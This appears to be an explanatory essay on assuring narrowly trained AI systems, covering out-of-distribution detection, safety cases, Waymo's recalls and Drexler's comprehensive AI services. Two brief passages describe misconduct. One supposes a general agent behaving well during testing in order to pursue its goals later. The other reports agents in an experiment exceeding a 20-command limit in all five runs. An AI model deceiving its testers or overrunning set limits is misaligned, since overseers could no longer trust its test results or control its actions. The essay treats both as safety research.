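With a perfect fallback, false alarms add work but don't reduce safety. If 1% of 100,000 cases are unfamiliar, the detector stops 800 of them along with 4,950 familiar ones, so 86% of its alarms are false. Staff who see mostly false alarms may check less carefully, which would raise the fallback's failure rate, f. If f is 10%, the false alarms do more harm than the specialist's errors on familiar cases, because they move cases from a system that fails once in 1,000 cases to a fallback that fails once in ten.

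How good the fallback is depends on the job. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that stops, but an aircraft in flight can't do that. A weather service has a good fallback in its physics-based forecast, and a hospital can send an X-ray to a radiologist if one is available.

The 29% figure also assumes two things that favor the specialist. First, it assumes the rival has no detector. If the rival had the same detector, with no false alarms and a perfect fallback, the break-even share would fall to about 7.4%. Second, it assumes the specialist fails no more often on cases the detector misses than on cases it catches. The specialist might fail more often on missed cases if the same features mislead both it and the detector.

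### How many cases detectors miss

Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detection on 14 image classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar images. When it accepted 95% of familiar images, the simplest method missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. In the example, a detector this weak would raise the break-even share only from 1.6% to about 2.6%, even with a perfect fallback.

Detection can be worse on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detection methods on three tasks: finding dividing cells in tumor tissue, identifying surgical instruments and recognizing Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The simplest confidence method missed 92% of the unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones, which would put the break-even share at about 1.8%. Methods that performed well on everyday photographs often did poorly on medical images.

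Confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar because it measures how strongly a classifier favors one known answer over the others, and that answer can still be wrong. Gutbrod and colleagues' classifier had an average confidence of 79% when it labeled an instrument in familiar surgical videos a "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to images from robotic surgery on pigs. A classifier can also be unsure which object to name in a photograph that shows several, even if it has trained on many such photographs.

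Distance-based detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs when the network was trained on a narrow task. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on cats, trucks and airplanes, then used distance to detect pictures of dogs. The ranking score was 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier could tell cats from trucks and airplanes without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so it gave both animals similar features. A network trained on a narrow task is less likely to learn the features that would reveal an unfamiliar case. A specialist may therefore need a detector more than a generalist does, but provide worse features for building one.

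A hospital mainly wants to know which answers are wrong, whether or not the X-ray is unfamiliar. Chapagai and colleagues found that confidence helped a little, distinguishing correct from incorrect flags with ranking scores of about 0.61 to 0.69 across the three test sets. In Hanoi, 57% of the better network's flags were wrong, and keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%.

Heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, did not help. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector tuned at NIH. It never improved the detector's ranking score by more than 0.011. An error detector can itself be brittle when used at a new hospital. For one network, more concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so adding the measure made the detector worse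 in Hanoi.

### Do broadly trained features work better?

The best recent results come from models with broad training. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) took features from general models and fitted detectors to unlabeled familiar cases. In one hard image test, the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of objects that resembled the familiar ones. The plain distance method's ranking score rose from 0.71 with the small version of DINOv3, a general image model, to 0.89 with the large version. A more complicated detector did no better with the large version.

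They also tested language models on CLINC, the collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Distance scored 0.79 with BERT, an older language model, and 0.90 with the newer, larger Qwen3-4B. The best fine-tuned BERT detector scored 0.82. But on another language test, BERT did slightly better than Qwen3-4B. The more complicated detector adds about 5 milliseconds and can run before a language model starts its answer, so a company could use it to reject a request or send it elsewhere.

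These comparisons don't separate breadth of training from size, because the better models were also larger. Li and colleagues compared two networks of the same size and general design, with less encouraging results. With the simplest confidence method, CLIP missed 66% of unfamiliar textures and a network trained only on ImageNet missed 59%. Their largest broadly trained model did better than the ImageNet-only networks but still missed 45% to 56% of unfamiliar images, depending on the test set.

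Some of the benefit comes from what the earlier training covered. Li and colleagues found a sharp improvement in models whose earlier training had included the collection that the "unfamiliar" test images came from. The improvement is still useful to a hospital, because a model trained on dogs is better at detecting that a dog is not a cat. But the test may overstate how well the detector would recognize something that was new to the broad model too.

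The developer of a specialist model might get this benefit without giving users a general model, by using the general model's features only to decide whether a case should go to the specialist. Assurance would then have to cover both models. Barkley and colleagues did not test such a pairing.

Training for higher accuracy does not reliably improve detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, trained on ImageNet in different ways. On average, detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard version, and then declined slightly. The best detector also depended on the training method, so a developer who retrains a specialist system has to test its detector again.

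### What theory rules out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar cases from familiar ones alone. They call detection learnable if one method, given enough familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the best result its type of model allows for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration. They proved that this is impossible in general if the two kinds of case can overlap, so that the same input could be either.

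Suppose blurred X-rays make up 1% of familiar cases and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all cases are unfamiliar, a blurred X-ray is about ten times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar, so the detector should accept it. If half of all cases are unfamiliar, the odds reverse and the detector should reject it. The training data contain only familiar cases, so they can't show which decision is right.

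Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any training set leaves gaps between its cases, and a gap may contain either familiar cases that nobody has collected yet or unfamiliar ones. For standard neural networks in this setting, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but far too many exist for any training set to cover.

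Detection is easier when unfamiliar cases are clearly different from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar case is at least some known distance from all the familiar ones. The detector accepts a new case only if it is within that distance of a training case, so it never misses an unfamiliar one, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. This might work for a photograph of a cat, which is very unlike any chest X-ray. An X-ray showing an unfamiliar disease, however, may look much like the training images, and nobody knows what minimum distance to assume.

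The theorems imply, as Fang and colleagues conclude, that nobody should expect one detector to work for every kind of unfamiliar case, but they don't prevent engineers from building a good detector for a particular kind.

### Testing the detector

Someone therefore has to choose which unfamiliar cases to test, and that choice can determine the result. The best method in Gutbrod and colleagues' comparison missed only 12% of the unfamiliar medical images that resembled familiar ones. With a safe fallback, that miss rate would make the specialist in the example safer than its rival, whatever share of cases were unfamiliar. But the method had learned how to weight its measurements partly from other examples in the same unfamiliar datasets. It was also much better at detecting new equipment than new biology. In the tumor images, it worked almost perfectly when the species, cell type and scanner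 all changed, but much less well when only the cell type changed.

Training a classifier on unfamiliar examples has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained one to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "other" category. The classifier put bottles and cans in that category but often misplaced hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to give low confidence scores to a large set of unfamiliar images. This improved most of its detection results but made it more brittle, reducing its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.

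The main obstacle to testing a detector of unfamiliar cases is that a hospital can't draw a random sample of diseases, scanners and mistakes it hasn't met yet. If it could, even a small number of tests would be informative. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a detector that catches 14 randomly chosen unfamiliar cases in a row probably misses fewer than 20% of such cases.

Using several detectors helps only if they fail on different cases. Li and colleagues found that combining confidence and distance scores helped some networks detect texture images but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets of images, which suggests that the two methods often miss the same cases. Directly checking the scanner type or the patient's age may add more protection, because it doesn't depend on the network's features.

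## What must a safety case for a specialized system show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A detector for unfamiliar cases supports only one part of it. For a specialized system that relies on a trained model, developers have to support six claims:

1. They have stated what the system is for and its operating limits.
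2. The training and test data cover those limits.
3. The system performs well enough within them.
4. Someone or something notices when the system leaves them.
5. The fallback is safe.
6. Monitoring after release detects changes in the system or its surroundings.

A safety case must state the system's operating limits precisely enough for someone to check them. "Chest X-rays" is too vague, but "chest X-rays of adults, taken on two named scanner models at three named hospitals" is precise enough. How broadly the system was trained matters little here, although developers who collected all their own data can more easily match the limits to that data.

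Developers show that the data cover the limits by counting the cases for each combination of conditions. Three hospitals, two scanners, two beam directions and three age groups make 36 combinations, so even 60 cases of each require 2,160 X-rays. Developers of a specialist model trained from scratch can do this for all its training data. Developers of a fine-tuned specialist can do it for the fine-tuning and test data, but usually not for the web images or text used in earlier training. Those images may well include rare conditions missing from the first model's data, but the developers can't prove it.

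Showing good performance within the limits requires testing on a random sample of real cases. The 3/n rule gives the number of cases needed, which is the same for both kinds of model. Departures from the limits are harder to notice with a specialist model if its features are too crude to support a good detector. The fallback must be tested separately on the cases it will receive, because a radiologist who reads ordinary X-rays well may do worse on the unusual ones that a detector flags.

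Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring systems with safety performance indicators, measurements that warn of trouble before an accident. If a driverless car should stay a meter away from pedestrians, its operator can count how often it comes closer. Frequent violations by one car may mean a dirty sensor, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or the safety case. Indicators are easier to choose for a narrow task, and narrow training may make them more necessary because smaller changes can cause failures.

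The amount of evidence a safety case needs depends on the harm the system could cause. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance weak if it supports a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest at one in a million and strong at one in a billion, the level they associate with fatal accidents in aircraft and cars.

### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

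Developers begin with the safety requirements of the whole system, work out which of them depend on the model, and turn those into requirements for the model itself. If a car must stop for people on a crossing, for instance, its model might have to find a pedestrian 50 meters away, even in rain or when a parked van hides the person's legs. Developers then set standards for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and hold back a verification set that the people training the model don't see. After training the model, they verify it against the requirements, test it inside the complete system, and plan how to monitor it there. If the evidence at any stage is too weak, they go back to an earlier one.

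Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labeled data before release and then stay fixed, so it suits a specialist model well. Developers of a fine-tuned specialist can also complete most stages, but their data stage does not cover the general model's original training. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the use of AI components to the older problem of using off-the-shelf software, or "software of uncertain pedigree", in critical systems. Engineers handled such software mainly by limiting how much the safety argument relied on it.

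### Operating limits in standards and law

In driving, the operational design domain covers conditions such as road type, weather, time of day and traffic. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, bases the whole evaluation on a safety case. It lists topics the case must address but sets no pass mark for a vehicle's performance. Its third edition came out in 2023, and Bloomfield and Rushby note its extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including training data and the argument for the AI component's safety. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has a lower status than a full international standard.

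Under 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, applicants define the operating limits of a trained component separately from those of the aircraft system around it. They show that their data are complete and representative for the component's limits, and monitor whether inputs stay within those limits. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not yet the most autonomous systems. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on more formal requirements.

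The EU's AI Act ties a high-risk system's obligations to its "intended purpose", which is the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. The data must reflect the setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. A company that repurposes an existing general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one with the same intended use. A major change to that use requires a new submission, although regulators can approve a plan for some changes, such as retraining, in advance. Under both sets of rules, approval is tied to a stated use but isn't limited to narrowly trained models.

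### Should the case rest on the model?

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They recommend treating the model as an untrusted black box and basing the safety argument on the guards around it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside approved airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can act as a guard, tracking the drone's position and taking over if it strays. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI pilot tries to leave the airspace on 1 flight in 100 and the guard fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. The drone then escapes on 1 flight in a million. A more robust pilot that tried to leave on 1 flight in 500 would reduce this to 1 in 5 million. Either pilot might be acceptable, because most of the safety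 comes from the guard, and engineers know how to assure a guard of this kind. If a job has no simple guard, engineers can sometimes change the job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that it doesn't need sophisticated AI to perceive other traffic.

But a guard protects only against the dangers it checks for. The drone could stay inside its airspace and still spray the wrong field. The calculation also holds only if the guard fails no more often when the pilot errs. That is plausible for a satellite navigation check, but less so when the guard and the pilot rely on the same camera.

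A driverless car is much harder to guard, because the guard generally needs its own AI to perceive the road. One compromise is a simple emergency braking system. Bloomfield and Rushby object that it addresses only some accidents. A study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and tests found that existing braking systems did not help in sideways collisions at intersections. The main driving system also has to avoid maneuvers that are safe but would set off the brakes.

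The alternative is a guard that also uses AI, preferably AI that differs from the main system. If both models learned from the same narrow data, they may miss the same things. Models fine-tuned from the same general model may also share weaknesses, much as Knight and Leveson's independently written programs failed on the same inputs. A company could pair a specialist model with a general one, but it would still have to measure how often they fail together.

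When a language model does most of a system's work, as in a tool that summarizes referral letters, Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking it will often take more AI. Conventional software can confirm that a summary contains the patient's name, but it can't detect that the summary left out an allergy mentioned in passing. By their argument, the breadth of training matters less where someone can write down what a dangerous output looks like and build an independent check for it. A narrow task makes both easier, whatever data the model was trained on.

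### Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis are the largest public test of these ideas in the United States. In 2023, Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company described its approach to the safety case, which aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". They divide hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture (such as a failed sensor), its driving behavior, or the running of the service. The paper explains the method but does not provide the evidence for any particular software release.

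Waymo's cars are closer to fine-tuned specialists than to specialist models. Waymo has said that it used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to train the part of its driving model that interprets unusual scenes, and then fine-tuned that part on driving data. It also bases simulations of rare events on a general world-simulating model from Google DeepMind. It has not published a comparison showing how much this broad training improves the cars' driving.

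Waymo's crash record is strong. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 3 crashes involving serious injury or death. Average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same cities, so Waymo had 95% fewer. It also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were reduced by 96%, but front-to-rear ones by only 48%.

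These figures come from Waymo, but the company uses crash reports that it must file with the government, and it publishes the data so that others can check them. The figures support a claim about serious injuries much better than one about deaths. By the 3/n rule, even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would not quite be enough to support a fatal crash rate below 10 per billion miles. Waymo also changed its software repeatedly over those miles.

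The human benchmarks also exclude freeways. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo vehicle, so it leaves out cases where a Waymo drives past a stopped school bus or through a construction zone without hitting anything. Waymo recalled its software over both behaviors in 2025 and 2026.

#### School buses

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the school bus problem to a software release of August 20, 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus, then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

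Waymo's monitoring detected the first such event on September 22, and the company updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. It reported no collisions. Monitoring had therefore caught a problem that testing before the release had missed. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing.

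Events that are rare per mile can still happen regularly if a fleet drives enough miles. When NHTSA (2025) opened its first school bus investigation, it noted that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

#### Floods

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. The car's response was unsafe even though it had detected the danger. Waymo had no software fix ready, so that day it narrowed the operating limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood.

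#### Freeway construction

The most persistent problems were on freeways, which Waymo's operating limits explicitly included. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25.

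Waymo then had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or injury. On November 11 California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo soon stopped using freeways everywhere. Its recall covered all 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the company was still working on a permanent fix. Before the cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the state that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

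A second recall that month concerned police directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer, then its view of the officer was briefly blocked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

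#### Would a guard have helped?

These failures are a fair test of Bloomfield and Rushby's argument. In the school bus and flood cases, the cars had detected the hazard but responded badly. A simple rule against moving while a detected stop arm was out could have prevented many of the bus violations without better perception. A rule to stop for deep water would have helped in the flood, though stopping on a fast road has its own risks and a car might mistake a large puddle for a flood. Waymo already had a separate layer of software that checks proposed paths, so having a guard isn't enough unless someone gives it the right rule.

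The construction-zone failures are closer to the hard case. Waymo attributed them to cars failing to recognize the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A guard can't enforce a lane closure that the car hasn't recognized. Waymo's June changes included better ways to identify planned zones. Maps of planned roadworks provide an independent check, but they won't show a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago.

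The recalls show that a good record on city streets was not enough evidence that the cars were safe on freeways. The failures look like brittleness, since a competent driver would usually keep out of a coned-off lane, but they don't show that narrow training was to blame, because the cars' models had some broad training.

### One system, two safety cases

A hypothetical system looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist still reads every X-ray the same day. The system may be used only for adult patients, at three hospitals and with two scanner models. The hospitals require it to miss fewer than 5% of collapsed lungs at each site.

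One version is a specialist model trained from scratch on X-rays from the three hospitals, and the other is a general image model fine-tuned on the same X-rays. Both produce a single score. Either can meet the requirement by catching about 60 collapsed lungs in a row at each hospital, or by missing at most one out of 93. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, finding 60 takes about 3,000 X-rays per hospital.

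| Claim | Specialist model | Fine-tuned specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use and limits | One document serves both versions | One document serves both versions |
| Data cover the limits | Developers can count every training image by hospital, scanner and age | Developers can count only the fine-tuning images |
| Performance within the limits | Tests on recent local cases | The same tests; public X-ray collections are less useful because the general model may have seen them |
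| Departures noticed | Scanner and age checks work, but the model's own features may miss subtler changes | The same checks, with features that may support a better detector |
| Safe fallback | The radiologist reads every X-ray anyway | The radiologist reads every X-ray anyway |
| Monitoring | A small change in the images may cause a large drop in performance | Probably less sensitive to changes, but a new version of the general model means repeating the tests |

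The weakest claim in a specialist model's safety case is that someone will notice when the model is used outside the conditions the case covers. Suppose a software update makes one scanner's images darker but leaves the scanner's model name unchanged. The check on scanner type would still accept the images, and the specialist model might start missing collapsed lungs without triggering the detector meant to flag unfamiliar images.

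Here the hospital has a second chance to notice a problem, because the radiologist's readings provide the right answers within a day. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would see about 14 collapsed lungs a week. If the miss rate jumped from 5% to 50%, the system would miss about seven a week instead of less than one, and staff would know within a week. A rise from 5% to 10% would add less than one miss a week and could take months to confirm.

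For the fine-tuned specialist, the weakest claim is that the training data cover the limits, because the general model's developer may be the only one who knows what that model was trained on. The local tests make up for much of this missing information. Off-task behavior is not a concern, since the system produces only one score. But the specialist's developers can't assume that broad training has made this version robust, because fine-tuning can undo that robustness. To rely on robustness in the safety case, they have to test the finished model on darker images and on images from other scanners and hospitals.

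If a radiologist read every X-ray, either version could probably be approved, and the specialist's safety case would be easier to document. The comparison changes if the hospital lets the system sign off X-rays without a radiologist, as ChestLink does with normal ones. A patient whose collapsed lung was missed would then go untreated instead of being treated late, and the hospital would no longer have a radiologist's readings to catch the system's mistakes and measure its accuracy each day. It would need a radiologist to read a random sample of the signed-off X-rays. If the sample were 1 in 20, the radiologist would find about one miss every three weeks after the jump to a 50% miss rate, so the hospital would depend far more on the model reading the darker images correctly from the start.

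## What does the evidence mean for comprehensive AI services?

Comprehensive AI services would consist of a very large number of specialized systems running together. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed the idea as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Developers would keep adding services that each do a particular job, such as translating a text, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. Drexler expects this arrangement to be safer, partly because engineers could test it more thoroughly.

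### Testing the parts and the whole

Drexler argues that engineers who build a system from distinct components can test each component alone and then test the whole. They can also reuse a component that has proved reliable, such as one for vision or motion planning, in a system with a new purpose. A component tested on its own has less reason to deceive its testers than a general agent, which might behave well in a test so that it can pursue its goals later.

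Drexler lists several ways to constrain components without understanding their inner workings. Developers can limit the information a component receives, shrink it by distillation, reset it to a saved state so that it retains nothing from use, or train it as a specialist with "focused curricula". Limits on information and focused curricula can make training narrow, but resetting works just as well on a broadly trained component.

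The claim about reuse is the weakest, because a new purpose nearly always brings a distribution shift. If engineers move a vision component from a warehouse robot to one that delivers parcels outdoors, they can save most of the design and training work but have to test the component again in rain and low sun.

### Broad knowledge for a bounded task

Drexler thinks a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a bounded task, and gives machine translation as an example. A good translator needs to know something about sports, chemistry, history and people's motives. Google's translation system at the time was trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs covering many subjects, but it only translated. Drexler also expected specialized modules to share what they learned, since a module for chemistry textbooks would benefit from mathematics texts. In his view, developers would divide up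 the training for efficiency rather than to restrict each module's knowledge to its own subject.

The proposal therefore requires narrow tasks, but only sometimes narrow training. Evidence that narrowly trained models are brittle counts against focused curricula, one of Drexler's optional tools, and only when developers use them without broader training first. A developer can build a service as a fine-tuned specialist, like Toyota's robot controllers, and still give it a single job.

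Translation is a favorable example, though. Drexler describes a translation system as a function that turns one piece of text into another, but a chatbot also fits that description, so fitting it doesn't limit a system to translation. Google's system was limited to translation because it had never learned to do anything else. TranslateGemma, which started as a general model, kept some of its other abilities, so a developer who builds a service from a general model still has to confine it.

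Drexler left open how many other tasks resemble translation in this respect. He thought broad knowledge would be harmless in a system that drives cars or plans a city's transport but could create enormous risks in an autonomous company that maximizes profit without constraint.

### What language models changed

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* described developers building relatively narrow systems and combining them. It came out in January 2019, just before OpenAI's GPT-2 showed how much a single language model could do. One general model can now translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler admits in a footnote to his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* that he had "no idea" how strong and general language models could become.

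Drexler has kept the proposal but changed the kind of model it relies on. General ability makes specialization easier, because a developer can fine-tune a general model, or even just prompt it, instead of training a new one. In the 2025 essay, he expects cardiologists and materials scientists to adapt general models to their fields. He also writes that "generality itself becomes a specialty": large models would interpret requests, keep track of the context and delegate work to smaller, specialized models.

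Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay, calls distribution shift a real risk but treats it as an engineering problem. It argues that people can trust the results of a well-organized system without trusting each component, much as institutions get reliable work from fallible people. Some AI models would propose plans, others would criticize them, people would choose, and specialized systems would carry out bounded parts of the work. On this view, reliability depends less on how robust any one service is and more on how the services fit together.

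### Would anyone keep the services separate?

One objection to comprehensive AI services is that general models make separately trained services a waste of money. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a specialist model costs $100 million per task, while training a general model costs $5 billion, plus $1 million to adapt it to each task. The general model then costs less in total once there are at least 51 tasks.

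*Orchestrating Intelligence*, however, calculates that the budget for training one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, because the computing cost of training grows roughly with the square of a model's size. Smaller models are also cheaper to run. But the calculation leaves out the cost of collecting data and finding experts to check the results, and Drexler acknowledges that these costs have held specialization back. Fine-tuning avoids some of them, so the objection is strong against training every service from scratch but weak against giving each service a narrow task. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that Drexler says little about the trend toward very large models that only a few companies can afford to build.

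Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. To write the critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo accepts that an advanced AI may contain modules, but he expects modules that training shapes freely to outcompete those whose roles people have to specify, or even understand. It may also be more efficient to merge services that need the same abilities. On this view, powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

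*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well tasks divide. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using language models from three companies. On financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a question separately, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

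These results support Ngo's view for only some tasks. They may also overstate how much dividing work hurts performance, because each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent and used part of it on messages. The team members were general models, so the study tested the division of tasks, not narrow training. It also measured performance, not ease of testing, and a hospital might accept somewhat worse results from a system it can check piece by piece.

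Even when a task can be divided, some overseer has to assign the parts and combine the results. Ngo worries that this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, which would make it resemble the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler's answer is to divide planning, criticism and choice among several models and people. But the 2025 essay concedes that a model specialized in coordination could direct enormous resources while having few capabilities of its own.

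The overseer is also the hardest part to test, because customers can put it to any use they think of. Specialized services make the rest of the system easier to test, but not the overseer.

### Ten services in a chain

Suppose a system passes each case through ten specialist services in turn, and any one failure spoils the result. If each service fails on 0.1% of cases, all ten succeed about 99% of the time (0.999^10), so the system fails on about 1% of cases.

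That figure assumes that every service gets familiar input. In a chain, most of a service's input comes from the service before it, and even a correct output may differ from the next service's training data. For example, a speech recognizer may produce accurate text without punctuation and send it to a translator trained on edited articles. Suppose 5% of each service's input is unfamiliar, and the service fails on 30% of that input, like the invented specialist in the earlier examples. Each service then fails about 1.6% of the time overall, and the chain fails about 15% of the time.

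The table compares this chain with one made of broadly trained services that fail on 0.5% of familiar inputs and 5% of unfamiliar ones.

| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar to each service | Ten specialists: chain fails | Ten broadly trained services: chain fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 14.9% | 7.0% |

The specialists are safer as long as fewer than about 1.6% of inputs are unfamiliar, the same threshold as for a single system. But each handoff in a chain of specialists adds new sources of unfamiliar input, so staying below the threshold may be harder.

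The calculation assumes that the services fail independently. If the same difficult cases tend to make several services fail, the failures overlap and the chain fails less than 15% of the time. If all ten services fail on exactly the same cases, the chain fails only 1.6% of the time. The calculation also assumes that nobody catches an error along the way. If a check after each service caught 80% of its failures and someone corrected them, the chain's failure rate would drop to about 3%.

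Kim, Gu and colleagues found that checks of this kind help, though the agents they studied worked side by side and not in a chain. When the agents worked separately and nobody checked their outputs before combining them, the team amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. A coordinator that checked the outputs first reduced the factor to 4.4.

Testing the services separately takes no more cases per service than testing the whole chain. If ten services pass 3,000 tests each, the sum of their failure rates is probably below 1 in 1,000, because the chance of ten clean records depends only on that sum. The chain's failure rate is then probably below 1 in 1,000 as well. Running 3,000 cases through the whole chain without a failure supports the same claim and also tests every service 3,000 times. However, a run through the whole chain gives each service the inputs it will get in use, while a separate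 test does so only if the testers use the previous service's outputs. When a developer updates one service, the next one's inputs change, and its old tests may no longer apply.

This becomes a serious problem if an overseer can combine services freely. With 100 services, there are 9,900 possible handoffs from one to another, and running 3,000 tests on each would take nearly 30 million cases. Engineers could instead approve a short list of combinations and block the rest, which would set operating limits for the whole system. That would make assurance much more practical, but the system could no longer combine services in new ways to handle unplanned requests, and that ability is much of what would make the services comprehensive.

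### Work that belongs to no service

A system can also fail when every service does its own job correctly. Suppose one service summarizes referral letters for a hospital and another recommends drug doses based on the summaries. A letter mentions an allergy in passing. The summary correctly gives the reason for the referral but leaves out the allergy, and the second service recommends a dose that would be right for most patients. Both services could pass all their tests, because nobody assigned the handling of allergies to either one.

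*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) identifies when failures like this are unavoidable. A service can always act correctly only if, whenever several situations look the same to it, at least one action is correct in all of them. If the summary is the same for patients with and without the allergy, and the drug is right for one group but dangerous for the other, the second service cannot choose correctly every time, however capable it is. It could still be safe if it had an option that suits both groups, such as asking a doctor.

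Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which three teams changed a shared setting and an AI model had to name its current value. The model got all 40 right when it could see the event that determined the value. When the event was hidden, it got between 12 and 17 right, close to the 13 expected from guessing, even when it reasoned for longer or several copies voted. Adding one sentence that described the event brought the score back to 40. Broader training would not help when this kind of information is missing, so developers have to decide what each service passes on.

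In another experiment, three AI agents planned, carried out and checked a piece of work. The team was allowed 20 commands in total. Each agent had good reasons for its own commands, but the team exceeded the limit in all five runs, typically using about three times its allowance. When the agents could see a running count, four of five runs still went over. When the surrounding software refused any command after the 20th, the agents made about as much progress on the task as they had without enforcement, though five runs are too few to be sure.

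Checking every handoff may not be enough either. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of the same steel beam in different units. If one of them divides by 25 instead of 25.4 to convert millimeters to inches, the result looks plausible, but a length of 1 meter comes back as 1.016 meters after passing through all three. In a test where agents merged lists of terms from different databases, 9 of 40 merges contained contradictions that could not be found by comparing the lists two at a time. Checking all the lists together removed all nine.

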